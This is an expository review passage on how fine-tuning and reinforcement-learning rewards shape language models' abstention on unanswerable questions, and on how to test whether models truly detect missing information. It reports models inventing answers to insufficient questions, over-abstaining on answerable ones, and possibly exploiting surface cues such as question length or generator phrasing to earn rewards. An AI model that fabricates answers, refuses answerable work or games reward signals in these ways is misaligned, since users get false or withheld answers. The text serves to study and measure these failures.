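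Deleting the 1,600 examples at either end of this ranking, or doubling their weight, had no reliable effect, but replacing their responses with abstentions did. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the 1,600 most negative examples this way raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained from 46.9% to 63.3%, compared with 50.2% when the same number of random examples were rewritten. Precision fell from 77.0% to 67.7%, so some of the extra abstentions were mistaken. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

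The gains were largest for questions that nobody can answer and questions with false premises, which together made up most of the 300 questions used to rank the examples. When a question lacked necessary context, rewriting the selected examples often helped less than rewriting random ones. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models didn't simply refuse everything more often. It also shows that learning to abstain on one kind of unanswerable question doesn't necessarily help a model notice missing context.

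The wording of the new responses may have contributed. Luo's team wrote 80 abstentions general enough to fit any question, so none could mention what information was missing. A model would have a harder time learning to give a response such as "The passage says where John was born, but not where he married" without checking the passage.

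## What does reinforcement learning do to abstention?

Refusal tuning gives a model responses to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily to improve reasoning in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The effect of reinforcement learning on abstention depends mostly on how the scoring treats "I don't know".

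### When only correct answers earn a reward

In the simplest scheme, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Guessing then never scores worse than abstaining, just as on a right-or-wrong benchmark. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows how this wears abstention away. The model writes several responses to the same question, and response i gets the advantage

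A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ,

where r_i is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Two are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73. The wrong answers and the abstention each have an advantage of −0.58, so training discourages them equally. If no response is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore never encourages abstention, and it discourages abstention whenever the model can sometimes solve the problem. The usual training problems all have answers,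 so the model also gets no practice with inputs on which it should abstain.

### Abstention before and after reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also did worse on mathematics and science, the main subjects of reasoning training.

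This comparison is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The developers of both reasoning models had them imitate reasoning that other models had written, so the models may have picked up a habit of always reaching an answer from those examples. Tülu 3 gives more direct evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of training:

| Stage | Training material | Change in abstention on unanswerable questions |
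|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | Up for most kinds, sharply down when context was missing |
| Preference optimization | Pairs of better and worse responses | Up for most kinds |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics and instructions that a program can check | Down |

The pattern was similar in the 70-billion-parameter version. Kirichenko's team suspects that rewarding models for clear-cut correctness makes them worse at handling uncertainty, which fits the arithmetic above.

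Longer reasoning didn't restore abstention. With up to 4,096 reasoning tokens instead of 512, s1.1 solved more problems, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable arithmetic problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many more mistaken abstentions.

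In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering. The reasoning versions generally noted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning anyway. In a small experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

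The models in AbstentionBench are old, but newer ones still have the problem. Gu and colleagues tested several open and closed models that solved most well-defined questions but abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of questions that lacked enough information. The Gemini 3.8 Flash and MIRAGE results described earlier are consistent with this. None of these results shows how much reinforcement learning contributed, since measuring that would require copies of the models from before and after it.

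### Adding unanswerable problems to the training

The obvious remedy is to include some training problems on which abstaining earns the reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tried this with four small models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They first trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP test set, down from 30%, a loss they call the "hallucination tax".

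The OpenAI model o3-mini then made some of the training problems unanswerable. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question itself. It chose the method for each problem and could decline if none was suitable.

In one of the original problems, consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the rest average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", the numbers could run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, or from 18 to 52 with 21 erased. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained on altered problems found that many sets of numbers would fit and answered "I don't know".

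Shi's team replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones. A correct answer to an answerable problem earned 1, as did a refusal of an unanswerable one, and everything else earned 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with this version:

| Model | Unanswerable maths refused (UMWP) | Unanswerable factual questions refused (SelfAware) | School maths right (GSM8K) | Competition maths right (AMC 2023) |
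|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model hardly learned to refuse when 10% of its training problems were altered, but at 30% it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions on average. Larger shares lowered some of the other models' accuracy on answerable problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these problems averaged about 45%, compared with 55% when it had trained on no altered problems.

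The models may have learned to recognize o3-mini's phrasing instead of missing information, because o3-mini wrote every unanswerable training problem and none of the answerable ones. One altered problem, for example, refers awkwardly to "the set of some positive integers". The results on UMWP are reassuring, because people labelled its questions and the models had not trained on them. The training labels were also noisy. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged that about 87% of o3-mini's alterations had made the problem unanswerable, so training may have rewarded a mistaken refusal on roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" problems.

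The result on factual questions is weaker evidence than Shi and colleagues suggest. They take it to show that the models reason about the limits of their knowledge rather than rely on surface features. But they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, and all their answerable test questions were mathematical or scientific problems. A model that refused every ordinary factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware without lowering its scores elsewhere. Adding answerable factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", would rule this out.

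### Judge-Then-Solve

A model can fail on an insufficient question by not noticing that something is missing, or by noticing and answering anyway. Gu and colleagues measured these failures separately, using a language model to check whether the reasoning mentioned missing information and whether the final response abstained. They began with plain reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete problems and problems with a missing premise. They used the following task reward:

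| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | Abstains | 1 |
| Insufficient | Answers | 0 |
| Well-defined | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Well-defined | Answers wrongly | 0 |
| Well-defined | Abstains | −1 |

With this reward, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's abstention rate on insufficient questions rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. After training, it detected the missing information in 77.8% of these questions according to the paper's text, but 69.4% according to the tables. The tables also show that it abstained in 91.7% of the cases where it detected the problem, which fits the lower figure. If the lower figure is right, Qwen detected the problem but answered anyway on only about 6% of the questions, and failed to detect it on 31%. The gap between detection and abstention was larger for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which detected the problem on 64.7% of questions and abstained on 52.7%.

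Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it. Suppose Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The model's reasoning must open with a judgement block in three parts:

- The "contextual audit" lists what the problem gives and what it asks. Here it notes the two fractions and the two slices.
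- The "integrity check" looks for anything necessary that is missing, in this case the number of slices in the whole pizza.
- The conclusion is a single word, "answerable" or "unanswerable".

After "unanswerable", the model has to stop reasoning and explain what is missing. After "answerable", it goes on to solve the problem. The researchers first taught the models this format with 1,091 examples that GPT-5.2 had written, then used GRPO with a reward made of four terms:

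R = R_format + R_consistency + R_task + R_length.

The format term is 1 if the block is in order and the reasoning then stops or continues as it should, and 0 otherwise. The consistency term is 1 if the model abstains after concluding "unanswerable" or gives an answer, right or wrong, after concluding "answerable". The task term uses the rewards in the table above, but counts only if the response has earned the other two points. A good abstention on the pizza question therefore earns 3, while a well-formatted answer with a made-up number of slices earns about 2.

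The length term applies only to failures and ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. Let L̃ be a response's length on a scale from 0 for the shortest failure in its group to 1 for the longest. If the model answers an insufficient question, the term is 0.2(0.5 − L̃), which favours shorter responses. If it fails on a well-defined question, the term is 0.2(L̃ − 0.5), which favours more reasoning.

In the results below, over-abstention is the share of well-defined questions that the model declined:

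| Method | DeepSeek: detected | Abstained | Over-abstained | Qwen: detected | Abstained | Over-abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

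Judge-Then-Solve almost closed the gap between detecting that a question is unanswerable and abstaining. This is partly due to the format, since a model that stops right after writing "unanswerable" has little opportunity to go on and answer. The overall abstention rate is more important, and it differed between the two models. DeepSeek improved greatly. Qwen's abstention rate on insufficient questions was 6.6 points higher than with prompting alone, but it also rose 4.1 points on well-defined questions, and its detection rate hardly changed.

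The judgement block may have been unnecessary for Qwen. In another run, the researchers kept a supervised warm-up and the length term but dropped the block. Qwen then detected 78.0% of the insufficient questions, abstained on 69.2% and over-abstained on only 1.6%. With the same training, DeepSeek abstained on just 61.1%, so the block helped that model. Gu's team ran each training configuration only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

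The method cut responses to questions that lacked enough information from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. Accuracy on well-defined questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. Plain reinforcement learning on missing premises didn't seem to harm performance on hard mathematics. On 450 olympiad-level problems, with eight attempts at each, Qwen solved two more than before and DeepSeek solved five more.

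Gu and colleagues also report that average entropy per token on insufficient questions was 0.63 nats with Judge-Then-Solve, compared with 0.36 for the original model. In an example they examined closely, entropy was high where the model named the missing details. They take this as a sign that the model stays uncertain instead of settling on an assumption. But the responses also became shorter and contained less calculation, which alone might raise the average. Comparing them with equally short responses to complete questions would help test this.

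The tests of transfer were better than those in the hallucination tax study. The training problems were mostly mathematical, while the test included history, science and medical questions, with both insufficient and well-defined examples. However, the main results average these together with problems from the same source as the training data, so they don't show how much of the improvement carried over. A model could also use length as a cue, because AbstentionBench's insufficient mathematics and science questions are shorter than the complete ones. The reward wouldn't prevent this, because it depends on the one-word conclusion and the final behavior, but not on whether the audit identified the right missing fact.

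### How sure must a model be that something is missing?

The task reward determines when a model should abstain. Let q be the probability, in the model's view, that the question is insufficient, and let a be its chance of solving the question if it is well-posed. Answering earns a point only if the question is well-posed and the model solves it, so its expected reward is

(1 − q)a.

Abstaining earns 1 if the question is insufficient and −1 if it isn't, for an expected reward of

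q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

Abstaining is better when 2q − 1 > (1 − q)a, which rearranges to

q > (1 + a)/(2 + a).

The threshold is 2/3 for a model that would certainly solve the well-posed version and 1/2 for one that would certainly fail. The format and consistency terms don't change these thresholds, because a well-formatted, consistent response earns both points whichever way the model decides.

The task reward never rewards a model for abstaining just because it can't solve a problem. If a problem is clearly complete but far too hard, q and a are both 0. Answering earns 0 and abstaining earns −1, so the model should guess. The same model should abstain under the scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers, which has a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). The task reward is therefore better suited to teaching a model to recognize missing information, and it would be a poor way to stop a model from making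 up facts it can't recall, such as birthdays.

In practice, difficulty could still affect abstention through q. A model that gets stuck may assign a higher probability to the problem lacking necessary information, and it will often be right to do so if insufficient problems are common in training.

The penalty for abstaining on well-defined questions matters a great deal. If this penalty is b instead of 1, the threshold becomes

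q > (a + b)/(1 + a + b).

Shi and colleagues set the penalty b to 0. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem should then abstain whenever it is more than 9% sure that something is missing. With b = 1, it would need to be 52% sure. The lack of a penalty encourages over-abstention particularly on hard problems, which may be one reason accuracy fell more on the AMC competition than on school mathematics. However, the AMC set has only 40 problems, and accuracy on a larger set of olympiad problems fell by only one or two points.

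### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards a model for identifying the missing item. One example gives the equation cos(arctan x) = x and asks for x² + y without defining y. The model gets a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for adding that the value of y is missing. It gets nothing more for asking about something irrelevant. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference. On answerable questions, the rewards are the same as in Gu's task reward, including −1 for abstaining.

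If c is the chance that the model names the right item when one is missing, abstaining pays when

q > (1 + a)/(1.3 + a + 0.7c).

The threshold is unchanged for a model that can always name the missing item, but for one that never can, it rises (from 0.60 to 0.83 when a = 0.5). Knowing what a question lacks is therefore more useful than a vague sense that it looks unanswerable, so surface cues help less. For example, an unusually short question may suggest that something is missing, but its length doesn't show that the missing thing is y.

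Liang and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples built from AbstentionBench, then applied GRPO with problems from the hallucination tax dataset, about 30% of them unanswerable. The table shows results on their own test, with two larger DeepSeek models for comparison:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and named the missing item | Over-abstained | Answerable questions right |
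|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 3B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Same model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Abstain-R1 without the reward for naming | 64.5% | 50.2% | 17.2% | 55.9% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 50.1% | 10.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 8.5% | 78.6% |

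Rewarding the model for naming the missing item added only 4.9 points to the share of questions on which it both abstained and named the item, but also added 3.2 points to over-abstention. The model learned to name missing items mostly from the supervised examples. Without them, reinforcement learning still taught the model to abstain on 65.1% of unanswerable questions, but the model named the right item on only 8.5%.

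Liang's team also varied the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions. Here are the results alongside the threshold from the formula, assuming that the model has an even chance of solving a well-posed question and can name any missing item:

| Penalty | Threshold for q | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Over-abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 82.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 63.9% | 22.8% |
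| 1 | 0.60 | 68.1% | 20.4% |

Over-abstention fell as the threshold rose, which the formula predicts. When the penalty rose from 0.5 to 1, the model also abstained on more unanswerable questions, which a higher threshold can't explain. Either the larger penalty made the model better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or the difference is noise between runs.

The test resembles the training data, because it uses the same parts of AbstentionBench and more problems from the hallucination tax dataset. Transfer to a different multiple-choice benchmark, Abstain-QA, was more modest. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and over-abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. Because Abstain-QA contains both answerable and unanswerable questions, this gain is better evidence of transfer than a high refusal rate on SelfAware. The model's refusal rate on SelfAware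 was already 82.3% before any training and rose to 91.4%.

Naming the missing item may also leave cues. A letter that appears only in the final question, like y, is easy to spot without understanding the problem. A missing number of pizza slices is harder to spot, because the model has to work out that it can't convert the fractions into slices. Scoring the two types of deletion separately would show whether the model had learned to do more than look for undefined symbols.

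### Rewarding the model for stopping early

If models notice missing information early and then talk themselves into an answer, rewarding them for stopping might help. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this with a reward called SURE:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Here, acc is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence does, the last term is zero.

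Suppose a model is reasoning about Jenny's pizza and mentions in sentence 5 that the number of slices is missing. It gets a reward of 1 if it stops there and abstains, 0.625 if it continues to sentence 20 before abstaining, and 0.125 if it makes up a number after those 20 sentences. A model that makes up a number without ever mentioning the missing information gets 0.5. The reward could therefore teach a model not to mention missing information, or to mention it as late as possible. Tsvilodub's team checked for late mentions and found that the models mentioned missing information at about the same point as before, or earlier.

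Training four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters raised abstention on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 points according to the paper's main text, or 14.7% according to its abstract. Reasoning on these questions shrank from an average of 1,261 tokens to 591. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points for a simpler reward that penalized every token beyond a set length.

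Much of the improvement in abstention would probably have happened without the efficiency term. The researchers also trained models with a reward for accuracy alone, which counted a correct abstention as a success. Before training, three models abstained on 69% of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions, excluding those about opinions or false premises. They abstained on 77% after training with SURE and 85% after training with the accuracy reward. SURE's main benefits seem to be shorter reasoning and better accuracy on answerable questions, which stayed at 72% with SURE but fell to 69% with the accuracy reward.

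Topic and wording give a model little help in spotting the insufficient arithmetic problems in this study, because QuestBench creates each one by removing one variable from a complete problem. A missing number could still make the insufficient version recognizable. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and every prompt warned that information might be missing, so the models had good reason to expect gaps. The researchers used other datasets to check that the models could still solve ordinary problems, but they measured abstention only on new questions from the two benchmarks used in training. On one such test, the SURE version of Qwen3-4B wrongly abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions.

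### Penalizing wrong answers

The remaining approach is to use the scoring rule with a penalty of λ for wrong answers as the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model has to work out who is who from what they say about one another.

With no penalty, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With λ = 1, fewer than 2% were wrong, and it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. At λ = 10, its abstention rate on the easier puzzles rose to 97% for a time before falling to about 10%. At λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

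Results were less dramatic for Qwen3.5-4B on harder mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, while abstentions rose to 34.4%. A similar trade-off appeared when the researchers trained a model on one set of medical questions and tested it on another. A single model trained to follow the penalty stated in the prompt worked less well. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for models each trained with one fixed penalty.

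These models learned when they were likely to be wrong, which isn't the same as learning when information is missing. All the puzzles and problems had answers. In the notation used above, the chance that an answer is right is (1 − q)a, so abstaining pays when

(1 − q)a < λ/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, a model with a 40% chance of solving a well-posed problem should abstain even if it is certain that nothing is missing. A model with a 90% chance should abstain once q, the probability that information is missing, exceeds 0.44. Low ability and missing information have the same effect on the decision to abstain, and a model trained only on complete problems has no reason to learn to detect missing information. One could test whether a model detects it by removing a statement from one copy of a puzzle so that two solutions fit, and removing a redundant statement from another copy.

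The experiments by Terven and colleagues have the same limit, since all their factual questions had answers. They compared four versions of this kind of training, varying how many responses the method compared at once and whether the penalty matched the threshold in the prompt. None of these changes consistently improved the results, but each run used only 504 questions, so larger runs might still show a difference.

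The two reasons for abstaining also call for different treatment afterwards. Mohamadi's team found that asking the λ = 1 model the same puzzle again, up to 64 times, until it gave an answer raised its share of correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Retrying makes sense when the model has failed to find a solution that exists, but it would be a bad idea for the question about Jenny's pizza. If a model correctly abstains on that question 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it abstains on all 64 attempts is less than 4%, so the procedure would almost always end with an invented answer.

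## How can one test for sensitivity to missing information?

In many of the results so far, the model may have detected that information was missing, or it may have responded to a surface cue. Several tests help tell these apart, but each rules out only some explanations, so a convincing case requires more than one test.

### Abstention rates and paired scores

A model can do well on unanswerable questions by abstaining on nearly everything. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz et al., 2025) presents 1,500 questions about 300 images of impossible or fictional things, such as what a mechanical horse consumes to keep running. LLaVA 7B, a small open model, abstained on 96.7% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60%. On 1,000 ordinary questions about photos, Gemini's abstention rate was only 15%, while LLaVA's stayed about the same, at 97.2%. When the unanswerable questions came with four answer options, LLaVA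 abstained on at most 4% of them and mostly picked the first option.

Adding answerable questions exposes a model like LLaVA, but it doesn't rule out surface cues. Many of the unanswerable questions came with AI-generated pictures and the answerable ones with ordinary photos, so Gemini could have abstained partly because a picture looked odd. Matched deletion pairs remove most such differences. Suppose a researcher makes a pair from each of 100 passages by deleting either a decisive or an irrelevant sentence, and two models abstain as follows:

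| | Abstains after decisive deletion | Abstains after irrelevant deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 20 points |
| Model B | 60 | 5 | 55 points |

A has the higher abstention rate on insufficient inputs, 90% to 60%, but B has the larger paired difference, 55 points to 20, because A also abstains on 70 of the 100 passages that still contain the answer. If a model's two decisions in a pair are independent, the margin of error on each difference is about 11 points, so 100 pairs are enough to tell these models apart.

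Testing A on the intact passages also helps. If A abstains on 65 of them, it tends to abstain in general. If it abstains on only two, the deletions are triggering its abstentions, regardless of what they remove.

Another score counts the pairs in which a model responds appropriately to both versions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as rebooking a flight. Each of its 263 pairs has one task the agent should complete and one it should decline or ask about. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that abstains at random with probability p, regardless of the task, gets both tasks in a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. In the invented example, A would get 20–30 pairs right and B 55–60, depending on how often each abstains on both versions of a pair.

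Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. An agent can also fail a pair because it can't do the task, so they separately report how often an agent abstains correctly when it completed the other task in the pair. Only the task that calls for abstention has been altered, so these aren't matched deletion pairs, and an agent could use any recognisable trace of the alterations to tell when to abstain.

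*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) builds pairs by giving each question several contexts, only some of which contain enough facts to answer it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model replace the phrase in a query that calls for abstention with a blank, then fills the blank with a phrase of the opposite kind, so the two versions share the rest of their wording.

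### Partial-input baselines

Before testing a model, it helps to test the dataset for cues that reveal whether information is missing. One can do this with a partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of each input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes removing everything but the chosen part from the training and test examples, training a new model from scratch and measuring its accuracy. For example, one can train the model to predict from the question alone whether the passage contains the answer. In a test like this on SQuAD 2.0, Asai and Choi got 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

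With matched deletion pairs, every question appears once with each label, so a baseline given only the question should get exactly 50% accuracy. A baseline given only the passage can show whether the deletions left a trace, such as a difference in length.

Many benchmarks have no separate training set. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide the test questions of such benchmarks into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until they have covered every part. They compare the result with the same model's score before training. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about space and objects in videos, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 without any video, partly because "2" was the answer to over half of the counting questions. On MMMU, which requires more specialised knowledge, the score fell from 34.2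 to 33.6. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so it was probably using what it already knew rather than patterns in the benchmark.

One could use the same method to find cues to insufficiency, with "sufficient" and "insufficient" as the labels. Both versions of a pair would have to go in the same part of the data. Otherwise, the model could train on one version and learn to give the other the wrong label.

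A baseline that does well shows that the dataset contains a cue, but as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that other models use it. There may also be a cue that requires both parts of the input, which the baseline would miss. Suppose each passage carries a mark, A or C, and each question a mark, B or D. The combinations A+B and C+D are answerable, while A+D and C+B are not. If all four are equally common, neither mark alone predicts whether the question is answerable, but a model that sees both can get every label right without reading anything else.

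Feng and colleagues tested a similar design with artificial code words, then looked for a natural example in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. A model that saw only the second sentence labelled 70.1% of pairs correctly. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. For example, the word "camera" was enough for the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. A person couldn't infer a contradiction from that word, but similar training examples paired someone smiling at a camera with someone crying.

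### Which deletions are decisive?

Matched deletion pairs depend on knowing which parts of an input are needed. Majmudar and Filatova estimated this for their linguistics-olympiad puzzles, which give examples in an unfamiliar language with translations and ask for new translations. Their Question Damage Score counts the questions that lose a necessary word when one example is deleted. Here is a toy puzzle in an invented language:

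| Example | Translation | Words found in no other example | Question Damage Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *mira tol* | the cat sleeps | none | 0 |
| 2. *mira ken* | the cat eats | *ken*, "eats" | 2 |
| 3. *suda tol* | the dog sleeps | *suda*, "dog" | 1 |

The puzzle also includes the meaning of *pavo*, "bird". The task is to translate "the dog eats", "the bird eats" and "the bird sleeps", and the answers are *suda ken*, *pavo ken* and *pavo tol*.

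Let C_ij be 1 if example j contains word i and 0 otherwise. Let W_r be the words from the examples that also appear in question r or its correct answer. The score for example j is

D_Q(j) = the number of questions r for which some word i in W_r has C_ij = 1 and Σ_l C_il = 1.

The sum counts the examples that contain the word, so it is 1 when example j is the word's only source. Without example 2, nothing shows that *ken* means "eats", so two questions become unanswerable. Example 1 is redundant because examples 2 and 3 contain all its words.

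By this criterion, 46 of the 53 real puzzles had at least one example whose removal made a question unsolvable. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, two questions require the word *hoti* ("is"), which appears in only one of the six examples. The targeted deletions removed each puzzle's highest-scoring example, while the random deletions could remove any example. Majmudar and Filatova tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling them to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't solve from the puzzle.

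GPT-5.4 abstained on two of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini on six and Claude on 30, counting cases with no output as abstentions. Only two of Gemini's abstentions and 21 of Claude's were on puzzles where the model had not abstained before the deletion, so only these could be responses to it. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between targeted and random deletions.

Claude's abstentions also look unstable. It abstained on 13 intact puzzles, but on only four of those after the targeted deletion and five after the random one. Running the intact puzzles several times would show how much of this was chance.

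### Right answers without the evidence

The models' average scores also fell surprisingly little after the targeted deletions, from 73.0% to 66.2% for Gemini, from 42.5% to 40.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 31.3% to 29.3% for Claude. But a deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions. In the toy puzzle, a solver could still answer one of the three questions correctly without example 2.

Majmudar and Filatova highlight 21 puzzles that Gemini, acting as a judge, called unsolvable after a deletion, but on which it scored at least as well as before. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Gemini scored zero both times on one of them. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90%, but it attempted each version only once, so the rise could be luck. Scoring only the questions affected by the deletion, over several attempts, would give a clearer result.

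Models seem to have answered some damaged questions correctly. One possible reason is recall, since the puzzles are in real languages and have been published online. Gemini got full marks on the Welsh and Swedish puzzles before and after the targeted deletion, perhaps because it already knew those languages. With no examples, Gemini still got 27% of answers right, GPT-5.4 17% and Claude 15%.

The models may also have worked out missing words from their parts. In Permyak, a language of north-eastern European Russia, *k'erkulan'* means "towards the house" and *k'erkuezlis'* means "from the houses". If one of these words is missing, a solver can still find the stem *k'erku* in the other.

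Finally, the criterion is sometimes wrong. It treats anything between two spaces as a single unit, so it can mark a question unsolvable even when the solver could rebuild the word. The paper describes this choice as conservative because if a word occurs only once, so do all its parts, but *k'erku* is a counterexample. The score can also miss real damage, because it ignores grammar and word order, and many Permyak questions require word forms that appear in none of the examples.

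As a check, the researchers had the three models judge the altered puzzles. Of the 46 puzzles that were unsolvable by the criterion, Gemini's judgment matched on 33, Claude's on 28 and GPT-5.4's on 23. The researchers had asked whether the original answer was still "valid", which is ambiguous because a correct Welsh translation remains correct even if it can no longer be worked out from the puzzle.

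When a test removes evidence about the real world, the model may still know the answer from memory. For this reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which withholds the evidence for some claims, does not treat a definite verdict on those claims as a clear error. Tests can avoid this problem by using invented people and places.

A model can also guess the right answer when information is missing. On a set of medical cases, a model with 30 billion parameters got about 60–70% right from the incomplete initial information alone. To detect lucky guesses, Huang and colleagues create several versions of each problem with the same visible information but different hidden answers. If John married in Boston in one version and Leeds in another, deleting the wedding sentence makes the two identical, so a model that always guesses Boston will be wrong on the second.

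### Problems with a provable gap

Researchers can prove that information is missing from a synthetic problem. In *TreeCut*, Ouyang (2025) generates arithmetic problems about food prices in which each price depends on one other price, forming a tree. In one problem, a burger costs $14, three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, and a sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs. An egg therefore costs $8 and the sandwich $11. To make the problem unanswerable, Ouyang removes a link needed to find the sandwich's price, such as the sentence relating eggs to burgers.

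The cut-off part of the tree always has one more unknown price than it has equations. Here, the prices of the sandwich and the egg are unknown, and only one equation connects them. Any change in the price of an egg can be matched by a change in the price of the sandwich, so reasoning can't determine either. The prices are random, so recall doesn't help.

The prompt told models to answer "unknown" if the conditions weren't sufficient. Subtracting the rate of "unknown" on answerable problems from the rate on unanswerable ones gives a difference like the paired one above:

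| Model | Steps to the answer | "Unknown" if unanswerable | "Unknown" if answerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 86% | 1% | 85 points |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 39% | 2% | 37 points |
| o3-mini | 2 | 58% | 0% | 58 points |
| o3-mini | 8 | 77% | 0% | 77 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 16% | 12% | 4 points |

These models are old, but their errors are still informative. GPT-4o solved 84% of the answerable eight-step problems, so weak arithmetic wasn't the main reason it failed to recognise the unanswerable ones. o3-mini solved every answerable problem in the test but did worst at noticing missing information in the shortest unanswerable ones. Ouyang checked 20 of its errors on these, and in all of them o3-mini had assumed that a dish costs the same at different restaurants. In one case, it used this assumption to conclude that lasagna cost $11 at one restaurant, even though the problem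 gave a price of $6 at another.

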